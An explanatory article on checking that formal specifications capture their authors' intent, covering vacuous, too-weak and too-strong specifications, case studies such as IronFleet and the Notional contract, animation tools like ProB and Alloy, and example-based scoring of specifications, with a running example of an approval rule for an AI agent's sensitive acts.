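# Checking that a formal specification says what its authors mean

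## How a proof can succeed against a wrong specification

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must or must not do. In formal verification, engineers construct a proof that every possible run of a program obeys its specification, and a second program, the proof checker, goes through the proof step by step. Over the past few decades, practitioners have scaled formal verification up to whole systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert C compiler.

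Verification can prove that a program meets its specification even when the specification is wrong. Software engineers use the word validation for checking whether a system built exactly to its requirements would be safe and effective in its intended use. In *A Case for Specification Validation*, Heimdahl complained that research effort went almost entirely to verification. He feared that the profession would use its improving tools to prove that software faithfully implements faulty specifications.

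### What a specification looks like and what a proof guarantees

The simplest specification is an assertion, a true-or-false condition that must hold at some point in a program. A procedure usually has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For a procedure that withdraws money from an account, the precondition might be that the amount does not exceed the balance, and the postcondition that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks preconditions with *requires* and postconditions with *ensures*.

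For a large system a list of conditions gets unwieldy, so engineers often describe an abstract state machine instead, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and the permitted steps between states. A lock, for example, is either free or held by one user, and the permitted steps are taking a free lock and releasing a held one. The proof then establishes refinement, which means that every run of the real program, with all its messages and buffers, corresponds to some run of the abstract machine. Engineers can also state a property of the event log, the sequence of events that occurred, without describing a machine. An example is "No two users ever hold the lock at the same time." Zave and Nelson (2023), in *No More Garbage In*, call the machine style operational and the property style declarative. For sorting a list, an operational model is a sorting algorithm, while a declarative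 one lists what must be true of the output.

Mathematically, each of these forms of specification divides a system's conceivable behaviours into allowed and forbidden ones, and a proof shows that everything the system can do is allowed.

The proof covers all inputs and all runs, which no amount of testing can do, but its guarantee depends on what is called the "trusted computing base". *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists its parts: the verification tools (checker, compiler, build system), the libraries, operating system and hardware underneath, and the specification. An error in any of these can void the guarantee. The specification is on the list because the checker compares the program with it but has nothing to check the specification against.

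### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a vocabulary in the 1990s that helps to locate the mismatch. Zave recalls that the two of them felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better. The result was "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), which they and two co-authors condensed in 2000. The framework separates the system from its environment, the part of the world that gives people a reason to build the system at all. The two meet at an interface. Three kinds of statement then need separate names:

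- W, the domain knowledge: how the environment behaves by itself.
- S, the specification: how the system should behave, as seen at the interface.
- R, the requirement: how the environment should behave once the system is in place.

The relation between them is that W and S together must imply R. (Zave and Nelson write D for the domain knowledge.)

Suppose the owners of a park want nobody inside who has not paid. This is the requirement, R. The specification, S, is that the turnstile's controller unlocks the barrier for one push after each coin. S ensures R only if the barrier is the only way in, one push admits one person, and whatever the sensor registers as a coin is money. These conditions are W, and the controller cannot enforce them. If there is a hole in the hedge, the controller still meets S and any proof that it does so remains valid, but people can enter the park without paying.

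Zave and Nelson's *Validation of Formal Models* requires W and S to be consistent with each other as well as to imply R, since a system cannot work as specified if they are inconsistent. Contradictory premises also imply everything, so an inconsistent W and S would imply both R and its opposite.

If somebody writes W and R formally, a tool can check the implication. This is worth doing because R is usually nearer than S to what people care about. But the proof only connects one formal statement to another, and whether R matches what people want is as open a question as it was for S. Formalising their wishes more fully just makes R longer. Zave and Nelson quote the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Goldweber, Yu and colleagues similarly argue in *IronSpec*, a framework for testing specifications, that a specification expresses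 a developer's intent, so proving it correct is impossible and checking it will always be a matter of best effort.

A proof can succeed against a wrong specification partly because a formula does not determine what its terms refer to in the world. Zave and Nelson distinguish a model's semantics, which is a set of permitted sequences of states, from its meaning, which includes how its terms correspond to the world. Designations, their name for plain-language descriptions of how to recognise an instance of each formal term, establish that correspondence. In their example, a formal model of baking defines a layer cake as a cake with more than one layer. A poor designation describes a layer as a distinct horizontal stratum within the cake, which would presumably include a stripe of jam. A better one describes a layer as a stratum *of cake* within the entire pastry. The formula is identical in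 both cases, so no tool that works on the formula could detect the difference. Zave and Nelson therefore hold that validation has to check whether the model is accurate, meaning that it describes the world faithfully, and whether it is comprehensible, so that it means what the people working with it think it means.

### The kinds of fault

Sorting a list of numbers gives a simple example of these faults. Goldweber and colleagues begin with a specification that they note many newcomers to verification write: the output must be in ascending order. In Dafny, it looks roughly like this:

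```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (out: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i | 0 <= i < |out| - 1 :: out[i] <= out[i+1]
{ return []; }
```

The *ensures* line requires each element of the output to be no larger than the next. The body ignores the input and returns an empty list, and the proof succeeds because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to be out of order. A program that turned [1, 6, 7, 2] into [1, 42, 100] would also pass. The specification is too weak to rule out these unwanted results. A second postcondition fixes this by requiring the input and output to have the same multiset of elements, meaning the same elements, each occurring the same number of times, in any order.

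A specification of sorting has to account for how often each element occurs. Zave and Nelson describe sorting in English by three properties: the output has the same length as the input, has the same elements, and is in order. A specification that formalised "the same elements" as equality of ordinary sets, which ignore repetition, would accept [1, 2, 2] as the sorted form of [1, 1, 2]. Both lists have three entries, both contain exactly the numbers 1 and 2, and the output is in order. Hardly anyone would object to the English phrase, but it has a wrong formal reading that is very close to the correct one.

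Suppose instead that the second postcondition requires the output to equal the input as a sequence. The specification is then too strong, because it forbids behaviour people want. Only a list that was already in order can satisfy both postconditions, so the proof for a correct sorting program fails. The developer at least learns that something is wrong, but may look for the fault in the program or the proof instead of the specification. A precondition that is too strong is harder to notice. If the specification requires the *input* to be in order already, the proof succeeds, and even a program that returns its input unchanged passes.

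A precondition can be so strong that no input satisfies it. Under the condition "the input has fewer than zero elements", every program meets every postcondition, since there is no input on which it could fail. Such a specification is called vacuous. Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its documentation page *Vacuity* contains a rule that requires both x > y and y > x. The verifier finds no counterexample, because no values meet both requirements, and by default reports the rule as verified. The conclusion can also be vacuous. Certora's *Checking Specifications* uses the term "vacuous assertion" for a statement that is true regardless of the system's state.

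A specification can also be satisfiable and nontrivial but describe the wrong property. For example, a hospital may want its waiting patients in order of urgency, while the specification orders them by admission number. The specification is both too weak and too strong, because it allows the wrong order and forbids the right one. Tightening or loosening it doesn't help, and someone has to notice that the formula uses admission number where the ward needs urgency.

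Faults of this sort also turn up in requirements that specialists regard as settled. Heimdahl worked with Rockwell Collins and NASA on a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and generates steering commands. The team turned a fairly mature set of English requirements into more than 300 formal properties and checked them against an executable model. One requirement, which Heimdahl calls well validated and uncontroversial, was that pressing the heading switch shall select heading mode if that mode is not already on. The check failed for two reasons. A higher-priority event could arrive at the same moment and pre-empt the switch. The system also has two identical halves, left and right, and a half ignores the switch when it is not active. Both behaviours were correct, and engineers had built them into the real product, but nobody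 had written them down, so the requirement as stated was too strong.

By the end, the team had modified virtually all of the English requirements, and the formal properties with them. They also faced the danger of vacuity, because many of their properties had the form "if this condition, then that", with a named shorthand for the condition. If a shorthand had been contradictory, the proof would have succeeded and meant nothing. Heimdahl also notes that the people who wrote the heading switch code by hand knew enough about aircraft to get it right despite the requirement. He calls this "collateral validation" and expects it to disappear when tools generate the code directly from the specification.

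### Three verified distributed systems

The standard defence of current practice is that specifications are much shorter than programs and proofs, so experts can read them carefully. Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems that experts had built this way. IronFleet and Verdi each contain a server that runs as copies on several machines, so that the service survives a crash. Chapar is a key-value store, a simple database spread over several machines. Each system runs to tens of thousands of lines and has a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications, repeatedly exposed the systems to awkward network and disk behaviour, and reported what they found to the developers.

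Of the 16 bugs they found, the paper classifies only 2 as specification bugs. Another 3 are in the verification tools, and 11 are in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In more than eight months they found no bugs in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously difficult to get right. This is good evidence that verification works on the part it covers.

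The IronFleet bug concerns a property called exactly-once execution. Networks sometimes duplicate messages, and clients resend a request when they suspect it was lost, so a server can receive one request twice. If the request is "add 1 to the counter", executing it twice gives a wrong total. Servers therefore number each client's requests and discard repeats. IronFleet's server did this, but the specification did not require it. To demonstrate the gap, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation to switch off the discarding, and the altered program still passed verification.

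*IronFleet*, the paper that introduced the system, claims a proof that each of its implementations "obeys a concise safety specification", and that claim is still correct. The developers confirmed that the specification did not require exactly-once execution and said they had known this. They had set out to prove linearizability, which means roughly that the copies together behave like a single server. On their understanding, this does not include exactly-once execution, and the application running on top could discard duplicates itself. They responded by adding a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug, because programmers who build on such a library generally expect exactly-once execution and would get wrong results without it. They also admit that the omission was not obvious to them at first. Whether a specification is too weak therefore depends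 on whose intent it is judged against. This one matched what the developers intended but not what a typical user would expect, and because both groups used the word "linearizability", they could believe that they agreed.

The other specification bug is in Chapar, in an example client rather than the server. One user uploads a photo and then posts the text "Uploaded". A second user reads the post and, if it says "Uploaded", fetches the photo. The store is supposed to guarantee causal consistency, meaning that whoever sees an effect can also see its cause, so the photo must be there. The final assertion should have checked that the photo is not empty, but it checked the post instead. On that branch of the program the post is known to equal "Uploaded", so the assertion was vacuous and could not fail whatever the store did. No other assertion in that client tested causal consistency correctly.

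Neither fault made the existing servers misbehave, but both would have let a faulty version pass verification. Even two is a generous count, because one is an omission that the developers dispute and the other is a slip in an example program. The count also covers only three systems, examined mostly by hand, and the researchers urge care in generalising from it. Goldweber and colleagues, using tools built for the purpose, later reported ten specification bugs in six other verified systems.

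The paper can be read as reporting more specification bugs if false assumptions about the environment are counted. Fonseca and colleagues define a specification as the properties that the system must satisfy and the assumptions it makes about its environment. They trace all 11 shim-layer bugs to a mismatch between what the verified code expected of the shim and what the shim did. Verdi's server assumed that one call to the operating system would deliver a client's entire request, and crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over one that can drop and duplicate packets, so a stale duplicate could overwrite newer data. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the proofs were sound but relied on a false W, the assumptions about the environment.

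### The Notional contract

Nobody at Notional Finance disputed what the specification was for. Notional runs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, where a user must deposit collateral before borrowing. In January 2022 an outside researcher reported a flaw in the contract's code. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, an attacker could have exploited it in four steps:

1. Switch the account to a special portfolio type tied to one currency, say ETH.
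2. Deposit a second currency, say DAI, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the dollar.
3. Call the switching function again, this time naming DAI.
4. Borrow against the result. Because of a logic error, the contract would now count the DAI deposit twice.

Immunefi ran the bug-reporting scheme, and its *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* adds that the researcher demonstrated the attack on a local copy of the blockchain, draining all 26.2 million DAI from that market. Nobody lost real money. Notional disabled the function in under an hour and promised to pay the full $1 million bounty.

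Three independent audit firms had reviewed code that contained the flaw. The code had also gone through formal verification, with a check that Notional described as "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability". Notional wrote that, through human error, the check "was not properly constructed" and did not work. Goldweber and colleagues report that part of the specification was vacuous, which left the whole too weak, so the proof passed with the bug in place. The title of the post-mortem they cite includes the phrase "a tautological invariant", meaning an invariant that cannot be false.

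IronFleet's developers knowingly left out a property. Notional's verifiers thought of the right property and successfully checked a formula for it, but the formula ruled nothing out. A successful result from such a formula looks the same as one from a good formula. It may do more harm than having no check, because a reviewer who sees the danger listed as verified has less reason to look for it by hand.

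### The approval rule

A small specification of a different sort will serve as a running example. An AI agent works on someone's behalf, and some of the things it can do are sensitive, such as paying a supplier or deleting a file. A log records three kinds of event, where the letter *a* names the act in question:

- approve(*a*): a person approves act *a*.
- revoke(*a*): a person withdraws approval of act *a*.
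- do(*a*): the agent performs act *a*.

These descriptions are designations in Zave and Nelson's sense. They also rely on some domain knowledge, namely that the log contains every sensitive act the agent performs, that events appear in the order they happened, and that an approve event appears only when a person actually approved.

In English, the intended rule is that the agent may perform a sensitive act only if a person has approved that act. Each approval covers one performance. A person can withdraw an unused approval, after which the agent must not act on it.

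Version 1 of the formal specification is a property of the log. Every do(*a*) has an earlier approve(*a*):

```
for every position i and every act a:
  if log[i] = do(a), then log[j] = approve(a) for some j < i
```

The log "approve(*a*), do(*a*)" meets Version 1. A log that opens with do(*a*) violates it, and so does "approve(*b*), do(*a*)" when *a* and *b* are different acts. Given a model of the agent's control software, an engineer could try to prove that the software never produces a log that violates Version 1.

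## Running a specification: execution and animation

An engineer who has written Version 1 of the approval rule can look at what it allows before anyone proves anything about it. Engineers call this animation. A tool works out which steps the specification permits, the engineer picks one, and the tool works out which steps may come next. At each point the engineer judges whether anybody would want the permitted steps. If the specification is itself a program, the tool only has to run it. It is less obvious how a tool could run Version 1, which is a condition on logs and contains no instructions for producing one.

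### How a tool runs a condition

The integer square root of *n* is the largest whole number whose square does not exceed *n*. Two conditions define the result *r*:

```
r * r <= n   and   (r + 1) * (r + 1) > n
```

Neither condition gives a method for finding *r*. But checking a candidate takes only a little arithmetic, so a tool can go through the candidates and keep those that pass both conditions. Programmers call this generate-and-test. For *n* = 10, the candidates 0, 1 and 2 fail the right-hand condition, because 1, 4 and 9 are not greater than 10. 3 passes both, since 9 is at most 10 and 16 is greater. Every candidate from 4 upwards fails the left-hand condition.

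The tool cannot try every whole number, so the search needs a bound. An integer square root is never larger than the number itself, so for 10 it is enough to search from 0 to 10, which shows that 3 is the only answer. Often nobody knows such a limit, and the user has to guess one. "No more solutions" then means only that there are none within the guessed bound.

Letting the search run past the first answer can show that a specification is too weak. If the author had left out the left-hand condition, the tool would still try 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn and offer 3, which is right. Only a user who asked for more answers would see 4, 5 and so on up to the bound. CZT, a collection of tools for the specification language Z, includes an animator that works this way. In a sample session from its documentation, the user applies an "Add" step with the input 3 to a state whose current value is 0. The animator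 prints the new state, with a current value of 3, and the user types "next" to ask for another. There are no more solutions, so the specification allows only one outcome for that step.

Current tools usually use constraint solvers, which reason about the conditions and can rule out whole ranges of values at once instead of trying them one by one. *Formal Model-Based Constraint Solving and Document Generation* (Leuschel, 2016) gives the example of finding *x* and *n* such that *x* is at least 0, *n* is greater than 0, and their sum is 2 or 3. The solver returns *x* = 0 and *n* = 2. The tool searches, as it would for a proof, but returns concrete values, as a running program does. Constraint solving can usually handle only a bounded number of finite values.

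### The dispute over executable specifications

Computer scientists once disagreed about whether specifications should be written to be executable. In "Specifications are not (necessarily) executable" (1989), Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued against it. They thought a specification should state a system's properties in whatever mathematics expresses them best, and that a language limited to executable specifications cannot express every property. They warned that authors who insist on running their specifications end up writing algorithms, which implementers may copy even when a different algorithm would suit better. An executable specification may also return one particular result where the author meant to allow several. Running it also checks only individual cases, whereas a proof can cover all of them.

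Perhaps their best example is finding the square root of a real number to within 0.01. The formula accepts an answer *s* for the input *x* if there is some real number *r* such that *r*² = *x* and *s* differs from *r* by less than 0.01. The formula is short and clear, but no tool can search for *r* by trying the real numbers one by one.

Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied by rewriting Hayes and Jones's examples in a logic language similar to Prolog. In such a language the programmer states what must be true, and the machine searches for values that make it true. Fuchs defined a sorted list, for instance, as a permutation of the input that is in order. When run, this definition generates permutations and tests each one. It is impractically slow for long lists, but it adds no clever algorithm for an implementer to copy. It also keeps every permitted result.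 Given the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) to sort by number, it returns both permitted orders.

Fuchs's most persuasive example is file comparison. Hayes and Jones had specified how to update a text file, given a list of deletions and additions. The reverse task is to find the changes that turn one file into another, and they said that an author would have to add considerable detail to make a specification of it run. Fuchs ran his update specification backwards without changing it. He supplied an old file of two identical lines and a new file with just one of them, and left the changes blank. The specification yields the two expected answers, which delete either the first line or the second, and three more, which delete both lines and put one back in different places. Fuchs mentions these three only in passing, but an author would want animation to reveal them. Few people would want a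 comparison tool to propose them, and somebody reading the specification could easily miss that it allows them.

He had no such answer for the real square root. He objected that the formula doesn't show how to calculate the number, and said that specifications ought to be constructive, which amounts to saying that Hayes and Jones should have written a different specification. Still, their formula gives some support to his case for running specifications. As he quotes it, the formula allows *r* to be negative, so it accepts −2 as a square root of 4. Anyone who could have run it on 4 and asked for all the answers would have noticed this.

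Much of the disagreement was about priorities. Fuchs considered incorrect software a more serious problem than inexpressive languages. He wanted users to judge a specification by its behaviour, because only they know what they want and many are uncomfortable with formulas. But he agreed with Hayes and Jones that a finite number of runs cannot show how a system behaves in general.

Later tools have removed most of the conflict between writing a specification freely and running it. In B, a specification language based on set theory, an author can define the integer square root of *n* as the largest member of the set of all *i* with *i*² ≤ *n*. Hayes and Jones had used the integer square root to argue that indirect definitions like this do not generally run. ProB, an animator from Leuschel's group in Düsseldorf, evaluates this one as written, giving 10 for *n* = 101 and 35,136 for *n* = 1,234,567,890.

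Animating a language as expressive as B is undecidable, so no program can handle every case. For example, an author can write Fermat's Last Theorem in one line of B, and Leuschel does not expect ProB to work out automatically whether it is true. Speed is also hard to predict. ProB took about 0.4 seconds to place 8 queens, 8 rooks and 13 bishops on a chessboard so that no piece attacked another of its own kind, but about 560 seconds with a fourteenth bishop. Industrial specifications can still be manageable. According to *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, engineers at Siemens used the tool to check properties in several rail projects, including the automation of line 1 of the Paris Métro. A few minutes of computation replaced about a month of one person's work.

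### What the tools show and how they pick scenarios

During an animation, ProB displays the current state, the operations that the specification permits next, and the trace, or path so far. Körner, Bendisposto and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding High-Level Formal Specifications into Applications*, compare the trace to a browser history because the user can go back and take a different branch. They also modelled chess in B, where the permitted operations are the legal moves. If the model lacked a rule, an illegal move would appear in the list, and any chess player could spot it without knowing B. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) describes a different animator but acknowledges that ProB's graphical interface is easy to use even for ordinary users.

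The ProB user chooses the steps, so the scenarios reflect what that user is curious or worried about. ProB can also generate scenarios itself. *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB* (Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation feature for statistical checks and uses it to compare strategies in games such as Connect Four.

The Alloy Analyzer usually presents whole scenarios. The user writes a model in Alloy, a language of sets and relations, and sets a scope, which limits how many objects of each kind may exist. The Analyzer uses a solver to find an example that satisfies the model within that scope, draws it, and produces another on request. The solver doesn't select for interesting examples, so the user may have to look at many dull ones. Zave and Nelson recommend asking for particular kinds of example using predicates, which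 are optional properties that need to be true only in some cases. A predicate might be "the input list is empty" or, in a model of a computer network, "the links form a ring." The user asks for an example of each predicate, then of its negation, then of combinations such as P without Q. Going through the output is a lot of work, they note, but a user who asked for a particular kind of example knows what to look for.

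Asking for an example that violates a property can reveal that a specification is too strong. One of Zave and Nelson's predicates is true when a network has no routing loops, in which packets go round for ever. Asking for a network that does have loops is a useful check, because loops are inherently possible when many machines make their own forwarding decisions. If the model rules them out, its forwarding tables are probably too restrictive to be very useful.

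TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+, shows the user less. The user fixes small values for parameters such as the number of servers, and TLC then generates every reachable state and checks each one against the stated properties. Normally it displays a scenario only when a property fails, as the sequence of states that led to the failure. Users who want to see a particular scenario can state as a property that it never happens. For instance, an engineer could claim that no log allowed by the approval rule contains do(*a*) twice, and TLC would return a log that does. Users who prefer to choose each step can load a TLA+ specification into ProB, which also reads Z.

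A user can also pick a single scenario by hand and use a model checker to test a formula against it. Salamah, Gallegos and Ochoa, in *A Novel Approach for Software Property Validation*, do this with a model that only counts from 1 to 20. The user decides at which numbers each event happens, and the checker reports whether the formula holds. In their illustration, an engineer called Sue has formalised the rule "a request is always followed by an acknowledgment". She puts both events at 4, and the formula holds. But she had meant that the acknowledgment must come later, so she adds an operator to the formula that requires this. This check exposed the mistake only because Sue thought of trying simultaneous events, which the English rule does not suggest.

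Tim Miller and Paul Strooper (2003), in *A Framework and Tool Support for the Systematic Testing of Model-Based Specifications*, tried to make the choice depend less on such insights. The tester draws a graph of the states that seem worth visiting and the steps between them, and a tool drives the animator through the whole graph, checking properties along the way. They reported that this exposed a significant number of problems in small and medium-sized specifications, though they were using their own tool. The tester still has to decide what goes into the graph.

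### Results in aviation and rail

In *The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements* (1996), McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues formalised the rules for keeping aircraft apart over the eastern half of the North Atlantic. The specification had more than 1,000 axioms, and the team's software translated it automatically into Prolog. Air traffic experts could then enter flight paths and check whether they conflicted. If they did, the tool could identify the segments concerned and the required separation.

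This simulator was one of five checks. The others were a check of grammar and types, a set of test cases with known answers, a review in which the experts read a structured English version, and some proofs. All five found errors. The review made faults fairly easy to locate and repair, but reading the whole specification proved impractical. The team could rerun the Prolog version after every change with little effort, but a wrong answer depended on many axioms, so it was hard to tell which of them was wrong. The subject was also unusually easy to simulate, because two flight paths either conflict or they don't, and the specification describes a fixed picture of the airspace with no sequence of events. The study doesn't show how many of the errors the simulator would have caught by itself.

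Heimdahl's flight guidance team simulated their model continually while they wrote it, and corrected numerous ambiguous, unclear and inconsistent requirements. But a model checker, not simulation, found the two exceptions to the rule about the heading switch. Simulation would have shown them only if somebody had thought to try those two situations. Heimdahl thinks significant flaws would probably have remained if the team had only built and tested the executable model.

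Leuschel's group went further and ran a specification with real trains. The Hybrid Level 3 concept of the European Train Control System (ETCS) lets several trains occupy one section of track by dividing the section into virtual subsections. Axle counters or track circuits show whether the section as a whole is occupied, but no equipment on the track does this for a subsection, so the system has to compute each subsection's status, partly from the positions that the trains report. Körner and colleagues explain that the group used ProB in an industrial demonstrator of these principles. In a field demonstration in 2017, ProB executed the B model directly, without translation into ordinary code, while the trains ran on the track.

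The demonstration shows that an abstract specification of a safety-critical system can run fast enough to operate as part of the real system. Because the model received reports from actual trains, the demonstration also tested some assumptions about the environment that animation at a desk takes for granted. It did not measure how many faults such trials find, and it covered only what happened on the track at the time.

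### Stepping through the approval rule

To animate Version 1, a tool keeps the log so far and offers every event that can come next without breaking the rule. With a single act, *a*, and an empty log, it offers approve(*a*) and revoke(*a*) but not do(*a*). The engineer picks approve(*a*), and do(*a*) joins the list. The engineer then picks do(*a*) and expects it to disappear, because each approval is supposed to cover one performance, but it stays. The log "approve(*a*), do(*a*), do(*a*)" meets Version 1, and so does a log with a hundred performances after one approval, so an agent with permission to pay a supplier once could pay repeatedly.

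The formula only asks whether an approval came earlier, and one approval can answer that question any number of times. Version 2 counts instead. In every initial stretch of the log, the do(*a*) events must not outnumber the approve(*a*) events:

```
for every k from 0 to the length of the log, and every act a:
  (number of do(a) in the first k events)
    <= (number of approve(a) in the first k events)
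```

Version 2 rejects the log "do(*a*), approve(*a*)", in which the agent acted before getting approval, because after the first event there is one performance and no approval. Comparing only the totals at the end would miss this, since the full log has one of each.

With one act and three kinds of event, there are 27 possible logs of three events. Version 1 accepts 14 of them and Version 2 accepts 13. They differ only on "approve(*a*), do(*a*), do(*a*)", which only Version 1 accepts. The two versions agree on all shorter logs, so an engineer who had set a bound of two events would have seen nothing wrong with Version 1.

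### Validation obligations

A later edit to the rule may bring the fault back, and if the engineer has not recorded the discovery, nobody will necessarily step through the same log again. *Validation Obligations* (2021) proposes a more orderly practice. According to the paper, engineers usually postpone validation until the model is detailed enough to run, so they catch mistakes in the requirements near the end of development. In methods such as B, engineers refine an abstract model in several steps, and at each step they must prove certain statements, called proof obligations, before going on. Validation obligations add checks against the requirements to every step. Each one ties a requirement to a particular check of a particular model, such as replaying a saved trace. The engineer records the result and repeats the check when the model changes.

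For Version 2, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Check | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive act needs approval | Replay do(*a*) | Rejected |
| The agent may perform an approved act | Replay approve(*a*), do(*a*) | Accepted |
| Each approval covers one performance | Replay approve(*a*), do(*a*), do(*a*) | Rejected |
| A person can withdraw an unused approval | None yet | |

Version 2 passes the three recorded checks. The empty row shows that nobody has yet looked at withdrawal. Version 2 does not mention revoke events and accepts "approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), do(*a*)".

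### What animation misses

An engineer who clicks only on approvals and performances will not find the problem with withdrawal. For logs this short, a tool could print all 13 that Version 2 accepts, and a careful reader would probably notice the problem. But with two acts there are six possible events and 7,776 logs of five events, so the engineer has to choose which to try. Even in simple arithmetic, someone who tries the wrong values can miss a fault. If the integer square root specification had "at least *n*" in place of "greater than *n*", it would still give 3 as the only answer for *n* = 10, but for *n* = 9 it would accept both 2 and 3. The fault shows only when *n* is a perfect square greater than 0.

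The animator may also be wrong. Heimdahl points out that if the tool misrepresents the meaning of the specification language, everything people learn by running specifications in it is invalid. This is the reason for building an animator on a formally verified basis, as the RoboChart developers did for their robot-modelling notation.

A viewer can also look at a bad scenario and judge it acceptable. Version 2 accepts "approve(*a*), approve(*a*), do(*a*), do(*a*)", which looks like two approvals for two payments. But the log would be the same if the page was slow and the person pressed the button twice, meaning to approve a single payment. To see the danger, the viewer has to know how people use the approval page, and an engineer who knows the formula well may know little about that. Consulting experts does not always resolve such questions. McCluskey and colleagues found that air traffic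 experts rarely agreed fully with one another, and that their understanding of their own field changed over time.

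## Testing a specification against examples and existing systems

In animation, a person judges each behaviour as it appears on the screen. An engineer can also list inputs and their correct answers beforehand, then use a tool to check the specification against the list. The same list can be used to check every later version and specifications written by others, which has become more important since AI systems started writing specifications.

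### Two scores from input-output examples

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed two measures that need nothing but examples. Each example pairs an input with a correct output. A specification is sound with respect to the examples if it accepts all of these pairs. To measure completeness, a program alters the correct outputs to get wrong ones and counts how many of them the specification rejects:

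```
completeness = (altered outputs rejected) / (all altered outputs)
```

Soundness and completeness are not much use separately, because a specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound but has a completeness of 0, while one that rejects everything has a completeness of 1 but is not sound.

A sorting specification can be tested on the input [2, 1], with the correct output [1, 2] and the altered outputs [], [1, 1] and [2, 1]. The weak specification, which only requires ascending order, accepts [1, 2] and is therefore sound. It rejects only one of the three altered outputs, [2, 1], so its completeness is 1/3. The full specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. It rejects all three altered outputs, so its completeness is 1. The score depends a lot on which altered outputs are used. With [2, 1], [3, 1] and [3, 2],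 the weak specification would also have scored 1.

A Dafny specification can contain conditions such as "for all x" that a computer cannot always evaluate by running them, so Lahiri's script uses Dafny's verifier instead. The script replaces the method's body with a few lines that fix the input and return the example's output. If the proof succeeds, the specification accepts the pair. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because a verifier sometimes fails to prove things that are true. Lahiri therefore scores completeness only after the verifier has accepted the correct output, and conjectures that the altered case, which differs in a single value, would need nearly the same reasoning. The method still fails on some specifications. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to consider every smaller number. The script handled 64 of the 153 specifications Lahiri wanted to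 check, though many of the others failed because it reads Dafny files crudely.

The specifications were for short programming exercises, and GPT-4 had written many of them. Other researchers had labelled each one by hand as wrong, weak or strong. The labels mostly agreed with the scores, but not for the exercise of finding the common elements of two lists. The researchers had labelled that specification strong, but its completeness was only 0.6. Its first postcondition required that an element occur in both lists if it occurs in the result, and its second that no element occur in the result twice. Given [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the specification accepts the correct [4, 5], but also [4] and [5], because it never requires that *every* common element be in the result. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that even the empty list passes. Changing "if" to "if and only if"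 in the first postcondition repairs the specification.

Lahiri found at least two more specifications with the wrong label. One, for removing one list's elements from another, had the same one-way condition. The other was meant to define the largest difference between any two elements, but it only required a number at least as large as every difference, so a million would usually satisfy it. All three specifications are short, and people looking for this kind of weakness had read them.

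*Beyond Postconditions* (2025), a later evaluation, depends less on the choice of examples because it uses a verifier to check both properties. It counts a specification as complete only if the verifier rejects every deliberately altered program when checking it against that specification.

The same scoring works for the approval rule if logs take the place of outputs. Version 2 ignores revocations, so an engineer might now write Version 3, which counts a revocation as using up an approval:

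```
for every k from 0 to the length of the log, and every act a:
  (number of do(a) in the first k events)
  + (number of revoke(a) in the first k events)
    <= (number of approve(a) in the first k events)
```

| Log | Wanted | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve(*a*), do(*a*) | accept | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), approve(*a*), do(*a*) | accept | accepts | accepts | accepts |
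| do(*a*) | reject | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| approve(*a*), do(*a*), do(*a*) | reject | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| approve(*a*), revoke(*a*), do(*a*) | reject | accepts | accepts | rejects |

All three versions are sound on these logs, and their completeness is 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

### Hidden tests for AI-written specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses examples to test how well AI agents write specifications. The agent reads each of 581 problems in English from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 of computation per problem.

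The hidden tests include valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs, because a specification can be wrong about any of them. The paper illustrates this with the problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number is absent. A precondition that requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], while one that checks only the length accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3]. A postcondition that doesn't allow −1 rejects the right answer when the number is absent. One that allows any matching position accepts 3 as the position of 20 in the first list, though the first 20 is at position 1 (counting from 0). Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri, so they call a specification sound if it accepts no invalid inputs or wrong outputs.

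To run a test, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it on the case. Verus could already compile simple specifications this way, and the team extended the feature to sets, multisets, maps and conditions on several variables at once. They also left out the proof that the compiled function matches the specification, since that proof can fail even when the function is good enough for testing, so the score relies on an unverified translation.

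Many of the tests come from a part of the contest called hacking. After a solution has passed the official tests, another contestant may submit an input designed to break it. If Codeforces rejects that input as invalid, it becomes a test of the precondition. If the input is valid and the attacked program gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes a test of the postcondition. These wrong outputs are more realistic than Lahiri's, which his script produced by dropping an element or adding a random number. Lahiri has since written that altered outputs should reflect the mistakes people and AI systems actually make.

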